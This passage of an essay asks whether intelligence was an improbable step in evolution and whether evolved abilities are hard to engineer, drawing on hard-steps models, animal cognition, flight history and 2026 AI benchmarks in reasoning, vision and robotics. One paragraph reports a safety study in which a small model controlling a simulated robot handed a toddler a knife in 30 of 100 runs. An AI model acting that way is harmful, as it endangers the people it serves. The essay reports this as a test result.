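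### Luck or a late start

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable the transitions were, rather than how many there were. They assumed that each transition had a constant but unknown chance of happening per year. Before considering the dates in the fossil record, they treated every order of magnitude of the average waiting time as equally likely, between the time a bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years. They then compared these possibilities with those dates, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every transition had happened in time.

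One version, which included the origins of life, eukaryotes and human intelligence, gave a probability of about 94 percent that a planet like Earth has less than one chance in a trillion of completing all three transitions. The dates could rule out very short waiting times, because a transition that normally takes a million years would not have taken a billion, but not very long ones, because observers would see the same dates however long the usual wait was.

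Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. Before using any dates, the model gave a probability of about 49 percent that intelligence had a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. The dates raised that probability to 94 percent, a real change but a much smaller one than a reader would infer from the final figure alone. If the average waiting time for each transition were capped at about 40 billion years, the model would give a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this cap is unreasonably strict, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

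The result also concerns the whole sequence, which could be improbable even if brains evolve easily. If the origin of life has one chance in a trillion, the whole sequence is at least that improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that the last transition might have been hard if language requires a particular combination of gene variants that are useless separately, because each variant would have had to spread by chance. But they note that others think language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did.

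Mills and colleagues dispute the assumption that the chances stayed constant. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans evolved late because the planet first had to change. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere seems to have reached that level reliably only about 400 to 420 million years ago. Humans could therefore have survived only during about the last 9 percent of Earth's history, and Carter was wrong to count the time available for evolution from the planet's formation.

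If the period suitable for human-like animals began 400 million years ago and ends 1.1 billion years from now, we appeared only 27 percent of the way through it. The chance of arriving so early would be 27 percent with one hard step in that period, 7 percent with two and 2 percent with three. The timing would then suggest that intelligence evolved among land animals with very few hard steps, and perhaps none.

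Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They assumed that vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen had risen about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. These assumptions made faster transitions more likely, but the model still gave a probability of over 60 percent that the odds were worse than one in a trillion. A late start can explain why intelligence took so long without invoking luck, but it does not rule luck out.

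In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues that any particular transition might have waited for the right conditions. But he thought their account left a "remarkable coincidence" unexplained. The major transitions are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain this because, when all of them succeed, each takes about the same time on average.

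The even spacing is weaker support for hard steps than it seems. Mills and colleagues examined the five most popular candidates, which run from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, and found that the longest gap between them is only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps are equally spaced only on average, and on any one planet they should be quite irregular. If five steps fall at random, there is only about a one in ten chance that the longest of the four gaps between them will be no more than three times the shortest. People also chose these candidates from a long list of possible events, so it is hard to know how much any pattern means.

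Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. If there were no hard steps, astronomers should find many old, Earth-like planets with oxygen in their atmospheres. Finding them would be good evidence that photosynthesis evolves easily, but we would learn little about minds.

### Clever animals outside our own ancestry

We can learn more about minds from independent origins than from timing. Our ancestors had to evolve good memories and flexible learning, so selection effects guarantee that we find these abilities in our own line. But selection effects don't guarantee that octopuses have them too, because a civilisation could have arisen on a planet where every animal outside its own line was as simple as a worm.

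Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how a further origin would change their estimates. If a transition has an average waiting time of β and other lineages had a period τ in which to make it, the chance that at least one of them did is:

*1 − e^(−τ/β)*

For octopuses, τ is about 560 million years. If complex animal cognition takes that long to evolve on average, the chance that it also evolved outside our line in that time is 63 percent. If it takes 56 billion years, the chance is 1 percent, and if it takes 5.6 trillion years, the chance is 0.01 percent. Finding such cognition in octopuses therefore counts heavily against the very long waiting times that dates alone cannot rule out.

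Octopuses, crows and elephants became intelligent separately, so the step from simple nervous systems to complex animal cognition is unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck. The ancestors of elephants separated from ours about 100 million years ago, yet Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that likens elephants to the great apes in tool use, sense of number, empathy and the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

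Birds and mammals both have circuits that process sights and sounds in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the mammalian cortex. In 2025 a team led by the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno compared how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with matching roles formed at different times and in different brain regions, which suggests that birds and mammals independently evolved similar ways of processing sensory information.

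Another team, in Heidelberg, compared the types of cells in the same part of the brain that year, with more mixed results. Birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen other cells' activity, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, are similar across these groups in the region of the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere. The circuits therefore seem to have evolved separately, but from many of the same cell types.

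Those shared parts are the main weakness of the argument, as Lineweaver's point about eyes suggests. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which animals inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses might also have had an obscure feature that made intelligence possible later. If that feature took extraordinary luck to evolve, every clever animal on Earth benefited from the same accident, and counting more of them would not reveal how unlikely it was.

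Nervous systems could be such an accident. Shulman and Bostrom treat them as having evolved only once, so their origin might have been arbitrarily difficult. They think engineers are more likely to face a hidden difficulty in the design of the neuron than in Earth's geology or its luck in avoiding asteroids. Computer models already predict the behaviour of individual neurons well, but they might miss something important.

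We also don't know whether the brains of these animals could develop into something like ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare these brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be adapted to other tasks. An octopus may solve problems by methods that would never support language or science, however much its brain grew. In that case, its cleverness would show that such methods are easy to evolve, but not whether human ones are.

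No other living species has technological intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the final step, from clever animals to a technological species, was hard. If clever animals produced a technological species once every 50 million years on average, the chance of another appearing in the 300,000 years or so since we did would be only about 0.6 percent, even if we had not interfered. In fact we have taken over the niche. If the first technological species on a planet usually does so, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet, whether the final step was easy or hard.

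The long period before humans is more informative. Lineweaver's dolphin example suggests that the final step was not quick, at least for dolphins. But bodies or ways of life that made technology useless could have caused most of the delay.

Shulman concludes that clever animals have three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems. A hard step may separate animals like crows and chimpanzees from humans. Or the distant ancestor we share with them may have been unusually lucky in having a type of brain that was easy to extend.

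If evolution's hard step came just before humans, engineers might match a chimpanzee's abilities and then stall. If it came much earlier, they might find the rest easy once they had a design they could extend. Shulman notes that in that case AI might go from the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee to those of a person with little warning.

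## Flight, wheels and other abilities that both evolution and engineers have attempted

Whether intelligence needed luck to evolve matters to engineers only if abilities that are hard to evolve also tend to be hard to engineer. Engineers have tried to reproduce many other evolved abilities, and their record is the most direct evidence of whether they do. Flight is the usual example, partly because people who reasoned from birds made two badly wrong predictions about it.

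### Predictions based on birds

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River right after launch. Two days later the New York Times mocked it in an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer guessed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need 1,000 years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings 10,000, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a machine that could really fly. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared, as Funnell (2025) recounts in *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*. Their longest flight that day covered 260 metres.

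The editorial's figures imply that engineers are a thousand times slower than evolution. One reason the writer gave was that no workshop can build a machine exactly as the mathematician calculated it, while nature is better at correcting its errors. Another was that a bird that needs to fly keeps trying until it can, whereas a machine is passive matter. The second reason is wrong about natural selection. The ancestors of birds did not grow wings by wanting them, and the process took many millions of years, not 10,000. It was engineers like the Wrights who wanted to fly and kept trying. The editorial was partly a joke, but its reasoning is an extreme form of the pessimist's premise.

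The geologist Joseph Le Conte had made a more careful argument in *Popular Science Monthly* in November 1888. He was answering T. W. Mather, who in *Flying-Machines* (1885) had found the subject fascinating but feared that most people thought it led only to "the almshouse or lunatic asylum". Le Conte reasoned as follows:

1. No flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, or 23 kilograms, so evolution seems to have reached a limit.
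2. An animal's body is a better flying machine than anything people can hope to build, so the limit for machines is no higher.
3. A machine that carries an engine, fuel and a person must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.
4. So a true flying machine is impossible.

Physics makes flight harder for larger birds. A bird twice as long as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much, but its wings have only four times the area. It has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up, which takes about 11 times the power, from muscles that weigh only eight times as much. Le Conte's figure was still too low, since palaeontologists have found pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, that probably weighed around 200 kilograms. His second step was a worse mistake, because engines soon produced more power for their weight than muscle does, and the Wrights' machine flew at about 750 pounds with its pilot.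 A limit on what evolution has achieved applies to engineers only if they have to use the same materials.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) used flight to challenge a common argument that AI will take a long time because evolution needed ages to produce some important property of the brain and nobody knows how to give it to a machine. He replied that this is almost no evidence of difficulty, because evolution makes things complex, mysterious and efficient even when a crude design would serve people just as well.

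He asked readers to suppose that engineers could build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, simply by making a plain neural network ten times the size of a human brain and training it for ten times as long. He thought our brains would still look exactly as they do now. Energy and the birth canal limit a brain's size, so selection would still favour clever ways to do more with less tissue. A childhood ten times longer would be dangerous, so selection would also still favour instincts over learning. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could find intricate improvements without any extra testing. And an animal with no instincts might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing, so much of the brain's complexity may direct the animal's abilities rather than provide them.

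A complex brain is about as likely if AI is easy to build as if it is hard, so by Bayes' rule, observing one should barely change the odds that AI is hard to build. This argument is convincing about complexity in general, but it doesn't show that any particular feature of the brain is unnecessary, and Kokotajlo did not claim that it did. He said that a pessimist has to argue both that AI needs the feature and that engineers will not work out how to provide it soon after they have enough computing power.

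His example was data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from little experience. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, and a person who learned as slowly as a network would be severely disabled. But aeroplanes work, even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would probably starve. A better version of the objection is that an AI running a company or leading an army would get too few examples to learn from, and that larger networks will not close the gap soon. Kokotajlo took this version seriously but was not persuaded. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments about energy efficiency and steering in flight, and both would have been wrong. Language models have since won mathematics medals after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so inefficient learning did not prevent that achievement.

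Kokotajlo also argued that brute force makes a design problem easier. The standard equation for lift shows how this works in flight:

*lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient*

The lift coefficient measures how good the wing's shape and angle are. A machine that flies twice as fast gets four times the lift, so a strong engine can make up for a poor wing. Kokotajlo thought that with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, people could have flown in very simple craft held up by rotors. More designs work when power is plentiful, he argued, so engineers need fewer insights to find one. He did not mean that making a bad design bigger would make it work, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with such an engine. He expected a neural network's size and training length to play the same part in AI as engine power does in flight.

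### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo guessed that people learned to fly soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its power per kilogram was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. In these figures, power per kilogram rose over time, and the first flight came at about the time engines caught up with birds. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

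By analogy, he thought it reasonable to expect human-level AI within a few years of when developers can train a network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He said the largest networks in 2021 were about a thousandth of the brain's size.

Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines, and most of the steam engine weights were for the whole locomotive. The figure for birds came from one species. Kokotajlo thought that none of this would change the overall picture, and it probably doesn't, because the engines improved so much. But he made his guess knowing when people had first flown, which is much easier than guessing in 1890. He called flight "weak evidence" for his forecast and asked for a more thorough study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature.

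Langley's failure shows that a good engine was not enough for flight. His engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed just over 200 pounds, which gave it nearly four times as much power per pound as the Wrights' 12-horsepower engine, but his machine fell into the river twice. The Wrights succeeded with much less power because they had better wings, efficient propellers and a way to keep their aircraft balanced.

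Flight does not require the power of bird muscle either. Kokotajlo estimated that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross*, a very light aircraft, across the English Channel. By then engineers knew enough about materials and wings to manage with that little power. The power engineers need depends on what they know, and Yudkowsky made the same point about computation. The date when engines match muscle is therefore at best a rough guide to when engineers can achieve flight, and the same is likely to be true of the date when computers match the brain as a guide to artificial intelligence.

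### How efficient birds and aircraft are

Kokotajlo's claim that a crude design can be good enough is easier to check, because researchers have measured how much energy birds and aircraft use. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines by how many kilograms each can move one metre per joule of energy, and by how far each can travel per joule regardless of weight.

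| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

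Katja Grace compared the efficiency of flying animals and machines in *Flights of wonder* (2020) and wrote that "Evolution mostly won." She calculated that a monarch butterfly can probably fly 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. The butterfly flies much farther than aircraft on the same energy mostly because it weighs about half a gram, so a measure that allows for weight is fairer to aircraft. By that measure, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine.

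The Wright Flyer flew despite being between about 20 and 140 times less efficient than the albatross. By the time of the 747, engineers had improved on its efficiency roughly fifteenfold, but the 747 was still less efficient than the albatross. This supports Kokotajlo's claim well, since people got useful flight long before they could match a bird's efficiency. But AI Impacts regards the comparison as weak evidence about the best that either evolution or engineers could do. It chose the cases informally, and efficiency wasn't the only requirement for the animals or for most of the machines, since an albatross also has to lay eggs and a 747 has to carry hundreds of people quickly.

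### Seven evolved abilities

Flight is a well-known success, and someone who wanted to make engineering look hard could have picked a failure. AI Impacts began a wider comparison of evolved and engineered solutions, but its project page lists no results. A fairer test needs a rule for choosing cases, so the table includes abilities that at least one organism has, that engineers have pursued for decades, and that we can define by their result instead of by how an organism achieves it. An ability counts as common if it has evolved independently more than twice, and as easy to engineer if engineers had a useful version within a few decades of serious work.

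| Ability | In nature | For engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels driven by a motor | Rare: two kinds of microbe | Easy |
| Powered flight | Common: insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats | Easy once engines were light enough |
| Sonar | Common: bats, toothed whales and some birds, among others | Easy |
| Nitrogen fixation | Rare: probably one origin | Easy, but only at high pressure and temperature |
| Photosynthesis | Rare: two ways of using light | Easy for electricity, hard for cheap fuel |
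| Self-repair | Common: many kinds | Hard |
| Self-replication | Rare: one known origin | Hard, except in software |

Engineers had clear success with two of the four rare abilities and two of the three common ones. Seven cases are too few for statistics, and others might classify some of them differently. Walking, grasping and vision would also qualify for the table, and engineers found all three harder than they expected. But nothing in the table suggests that the number of times an ability evolved is a good guide to how hard it is to build.

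Engineers often succeeded by a route that was closed to living things. Plants need nitrogen in a form they can use, but the two atoms in a molecule of nitrogen gas are tightly bound. Certain microbes separate them with an enzyme at ordinary temperatures. The chemist Fritz Haber separated them in 1909 with a metal catalyst, and by 1913 a factory was using his process at several hundred degrees and about 200 times atmospheric pressure, conditions no cell could survive. Engineers also developed sonar without copying animals. Reginald Fessenden detected an iceberg by its echo in 1914, about a quarter of a century before biologists established that bats find their way by ultrasound.

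Whether engineers have matched photosynthesis depends on how it is defined. Ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while crops usually store 1 or 2 percent of it. But a plant also makes its own fuel from air and water and builds and maintains its own leaves, and nobody can yet build a machine that does all of this cheaply.

Self-replication may not count against the optimist's premise, which covers only abilities that were not hard for evolution to produce. No machine can build a copy of itself from raw materials, though a bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes. But all known life inherited this ability from a common ancestor, so its origin may have taken extraordinary luck.

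Self-repair is a more serious problem for the optimist, because animals and plants have evolved many different ways to heal. But they started with cells that could already divide and replace one another, and engineers have no such parts. An ability can therefore be easy for evolution simply because of what its lineages already had. Engineers also have less reason to pursue self-repair when they can send a mechanic, so their record, like evolution's, leaves it unclear how much of an ability's rarity is due to difficulty and how much to lack of benefit.

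### Why large animals have no wheels

The wheel is the best-known example of something that is easy to engineer but has almost never evolved. Hannun says it evolved once, in bacteria, but another group of microbes, the archaea, have a rotating tail that evolved separately. No large animal travels on wheels. Biologists offer two kinds of explanation for this, that wheels are hard to evolve and that they would bring animals little benefit.

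Gould favoured the first. In his 1981 essay "Kingdoms Without Wheels", excerpted in *Counterfactual Question of the Day*, he asked how blood, nutrients and nerve impulses could get from an axle to a living wheel that turns freely. Richard Dawkins thought the tangle of blood vessels "too vivid to need spelling out", as Wolchover reports in *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* Muscles are also badly suited to turning a wheel. A muscle pulls on the two parts it is attached to, so it cannot keep turning one of them in the same direction without a crank. Half a wheel is probably no use to an animal either, so selection would not favour the early stages.

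These obstacles are serious but perhaps not absolute. A wheel could be made of keratin, the dead material in hair and nails, and so need no blood. Some mussels and snails have a loose rod in the gut that spins to help them digest food. But nobody has described a series of stages, each useful to the animal, that would lead from such a rod to a wheel it could travel on.

The anatomist Michael LaBarbera stressed how little an animal would gain from wheels. Wheels roll well on hard, flat surfaces, but resistance can be five to eight times as great on soil as on concrete, and ten to fifteen times as great on sand. Science Musings (1993) gives the example of a wheelchair, which a six-inch kerb can stop. It also reports LaBarbera's figures for propellers, which are wheels of a sort. A ship's propeller turns about 60 percent of its power into thrust and an aircraft's about 80 percent, but a flapping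 tail or wing can reach 96 percent. People gave up wheels across much of the Middle East and North Africa after Roman roads fell into disrepair, because camels carried goods better.

Animals that roll their whole bodies help to separate the two explanations. They need no axle, so they avoid the trouble with blood vessels and nerves. Yet few animals roll, and those that do mostly use it to escape, like the spiders that cartwheel down sand dunes in Namibia. If rolling were a great way to travel, we would expect to see more of it. Low payoff therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though rolling also has the drawback of spinning the animal's head. Microbes avoid both the difficulty of supplying a rotating part and the low payoff. They are small enough for nutrients to reach every part without blood, and a rotating corkscrew is an efficient way to swim in water, which is effectively very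 thick at their size.

The wheel is a weaker counterexample to the pessimist than it first appears. If animals would seldom have benefited from wheels, their absence is not good evidence that wheels were hard to evolve. People found wheels useful largely because they also built roads.

### How far flight resembles intelligence

Critics of the analogy can point out that flight had a simple physical theory. Engineers could describe lift with one short equation and test a small wing in a wind tunnel, as the Wrights did in 1901. By the 1890s they had also divided flight into problems such as lift, power, balance, steering and landing, and could make progress on each. AI developers have no similar equation for predicting how intelligent a system will be.

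The contrast seems larger in hindsight than it was. The equation contains a lift coefficient that the Wrights had to measure, because nobody could yet calculate it reliably from a wing's shape. Some people who watched buzzards soar without flapping did not realise that the birds were riding on rising air. Kokotajlo notes that the theory of flapping flight is still incomplete. The Wrights needed good measurements more than a full explanation, and AI developers can also measure how well a system performs without understanding how it works. But the Wrights could tell that they had succeeded when their machine stayed in the air, whereas an AI system can do very well on a test of reasoning and still lack other abilities that people count as intelligence.

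Flight evolved four times, which suggests that it is fairly easy to reach from several starting points, while technological intelligence evolved only once. If the number of origins were a good guide to engineering difficulty, the success of aircraft would make intelligence look easier to engineer than it is. Nitrogen fixation is a closer precedent because it probably evolved only once, and engineers managed it within a few years of discovering a suitable catalyst. But it is a much narrower task than thinking, and chemists knew exactly which molecule they wanted to make.

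One answer is that other animals have most human abilities, and only the full combination is rare. But this could weaken Kokotajlo's forecast, because if human intelligence consists of different mechanisms that had to evolve separately, enlarging a single simple network may not be enough to reproduce it. The forecast could still hold if training can produce those mechanisms without engineers designing each one.

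## Where machines exceed animals and where they do not

Flight and sonar are physical abilities, so engineers' success with them is only indirect evidence about minds. Artificial intelligence provides more direct evidence, because machines now have some of the mental abilities of animals and people but lack others. If rarer abilities were harder to engineer, machines should have mastered perception and movement long before abstract reasoning, since nearly all animals perceive and move but only humans prove theorems. Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec expected the reverse, because they judged an ability's difficulty by how long it had been evolving.

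### The age of an ability

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks dated the first vertebrates to about 550 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, so humans have existed for less than half of one percent of the time that vertebrates have. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about well enough to survive and reproduce.

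Moravec had made a similar observation, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* in 1988. Computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, he wrote, but it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that natural selection has had a very long time to refine how animals see and move, so we do both very well without noticing. He suggested that abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old and that it seems difficult mainly because we are still bad at it.

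Brooks argues that it is hard to build anything that can see and move, while Moravec makes the weaker claim that it is hard to match a person at these skills. If Moravec is right and Brooks is wrong, engineers might find it quite easy to build a machine that sees as well as a snail.

Both men judged difficulty by how long evolution took, which is a questionable measure. A hard step can happen quickly by luck, as in Hanson's example of the locks, and an easy one can be delayed because it brings little benefit or because there is too little oxygen. The achievements of early AI cannot confirm Moravec's explanation either, because he already knew about them. By 1988, programs had been solving algebra problems and playing checkers for decades. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything and calls it "a statement about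 what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on". Researchers spend little time on tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so they disproportionately discuss tasks where the two differ. A better test is to compare how far reasoning, perception and movement advanced once engineers had worked hard on all three.

### Reasoning

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, by the day after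 the models found it.

The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts. It calls this the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the figure does not apply to every kind of work.

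*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two further achievements: gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest for university students, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. No animal except humans does anything like this, and very few people can. Although these abilities are rare among species, they were evidently not the last ones that engineers could reproduce.

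### Seeing

Kelly and colleagues then looked for what the same models get wrong. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

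The 73 percent is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it depends on how many of the questions involved images. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and chose ones where a failure would look absurd. They were deliberately selecting tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which is the kind of selection that worries Narayanan. The questions are also a poor way to compare machines with animals. For example, one is to list the colours of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which a hawk would fail however good its eyesight.

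Other tests involve skills that do not depend on reading. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), AI systems could recognise a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette, but were bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks based on skills people develop in their first months of life, such as telling similar patterns apart. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the wrong piece to fill a gap in a honeycomb.

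These results come from models that developers have since replaced, but newer ones make similar mistakes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a picture of a library shelf with gaps between the books. Three leading models each answered on all three attempts that there was no room for two more books. They also answered that the taut chains pulling a plough were slack. Elorian picked these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often such mistakes occur.

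### Moving and handling things

Language models can now control a robot by writing code and looking through its camera. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It practiced each of ten tasks for five episodes, kept the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

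The models' success varied greatly by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra added numbers correctly on an abacus in all ten scenes. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots show a similar mixture. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a company that evaluates robot-control systems ranks two language models above every system designed specifically for robots. Yet on the hardest tasks in one real-robot test, the best language model fully finishes only one in ten. Each success takes about $115 of computation and 30 minutes, longer than an animal could spend on each movement and still feed itself.

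These figures may soon be out of date. On the five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes another test, in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for a model released two months earlier. Astra was also the first AI in that test to tie a knot in a rope. Weaver birds tie knots in strips of grass when they build their nests.

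Robots can be much more reliable at a narrow job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots from images and instructions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot using the model picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96 percent success. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked.

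Language models seem to be better at deciding what a robot should do than at doing it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading models beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One robot correctly identified a pot but grasped it awkwardly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

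Anthropic had found something similar with earlier models, which mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In Ilie, Freeman and Troy's *Project Fetch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone and was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team at everything the teams had managed to do with a robot dog. But one of the obstacles for those teams had been connecting to the robot, a programming problem that real dogs don't face. Ilie and colleagues thought robotics was far from solved.

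*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, in writing and in a robot simulation. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about the situations, but when they had to control the simulated robot, they often failed to understand what was around them. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so such failure rates would not apply to ordinary use. Each model faced both the written and simulated versions, so the gap cannot come from comparing one model that reasons well with another that controls a robot badly.

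Household robots are an imperfect test of Brooks's argument because some of their tasks need skilled hands, which are rare in nature. Most animals can walk to a goal, but hardly any could load a dishwasher, and people use their hands for things no other animal attempts. The robots' failures with dishes and laundry are therefore consistent with the idea that rare abilities are hard to engineer, while their success at walking counts against the idea that ancient abilities are hard to engineer. A fairer test of what evolution has had a long time to refine would be chasing prey over rough ground or leaping between branches.

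### Tests borrowed from animal laboratories

The most direct attempt to compare AI with animals is Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which a ball-shaped agent looks for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it as a way to test machines as psychologists test animals. Green and yellow spheres stand for food, and touching a red one ends the episode with a penalty. Some walls are transparent and some blocks can slide. The agent loses points as time passes, so it does best by reaching the food quickly.

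The full set has 900 tasks at ten levels. The easiest only require the agent to reach food it can see. At other levels it has to get round obstacles, remember food that has disappeared behind a wall, or use an object as a tool to reach it. More than 60 teams entered a competition in 2019 without seeing the tasks beforehand, so they could not train their agents on them. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best agents did significantly worse than a human child in all but three of the ten categories. The exceptions were finding food, judging numbers and keeping track of an arena the agent cannot see.

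Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same kind of test in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. They chose 40 tasks, four from each level, that 59 children aged six to ten had already attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro tried each task three times. After seeing each picture of the arena, a model could write a short plan and then commands such as "go forward ten units" or "turn right 90 degrees".

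The models completed some tasks on the two easiest levels and only occasional ones on the harder levels. The children did clearly better, and no model beat the ten best competition agents on any level. Mecattaf and colleagues then showed the models a worked example, much as the children had watched a two-minute video. The example made little difference overall, though GPT-4o's score on the third level rose to the lower end of the children's range.

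Clumsy controls probably account for part of the gap. The models saw only one picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned in a full circle could miss food it had faced halfway through the turn. They often lined up with the food, just missed it and had to turn back. They could issue at most 30 sets of commands in an episode, while children could steer continuously and improve from one arena to the next. The models also date from 2024, and their scores are a poor guide to Astra, which could practise, keep notes and write its own code for the humanoid.

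Mecattaf and colleagues tested no live animals. A task based on an animal experiment differs from the experiment itself, since a real animal can smell the food, feel the floor and want to eat. Animal-AI's designers also left out many tasks that some animals can solve, because they thought those tasks were too difficult for the AI of 2019. Even an agent with a perfect score would therefore not have matched the cleverest animals.

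### What researchers seldom compare

An animal in the wild has to learn from very few attempts, because a mistake can kill it and it can't start the same situation over. In the 1930s the biologist Niko Tinbergen placed a ring of pine cones round the entrance to a digger wasp's nest while the wasp was inside. When the wasp left, it circled above the nest for a few seconds. Tinbergen moved the cones while it was away, and when it came back it searched for its nest in the middle of the ring, because it had learned the new landmark in that one short flight.

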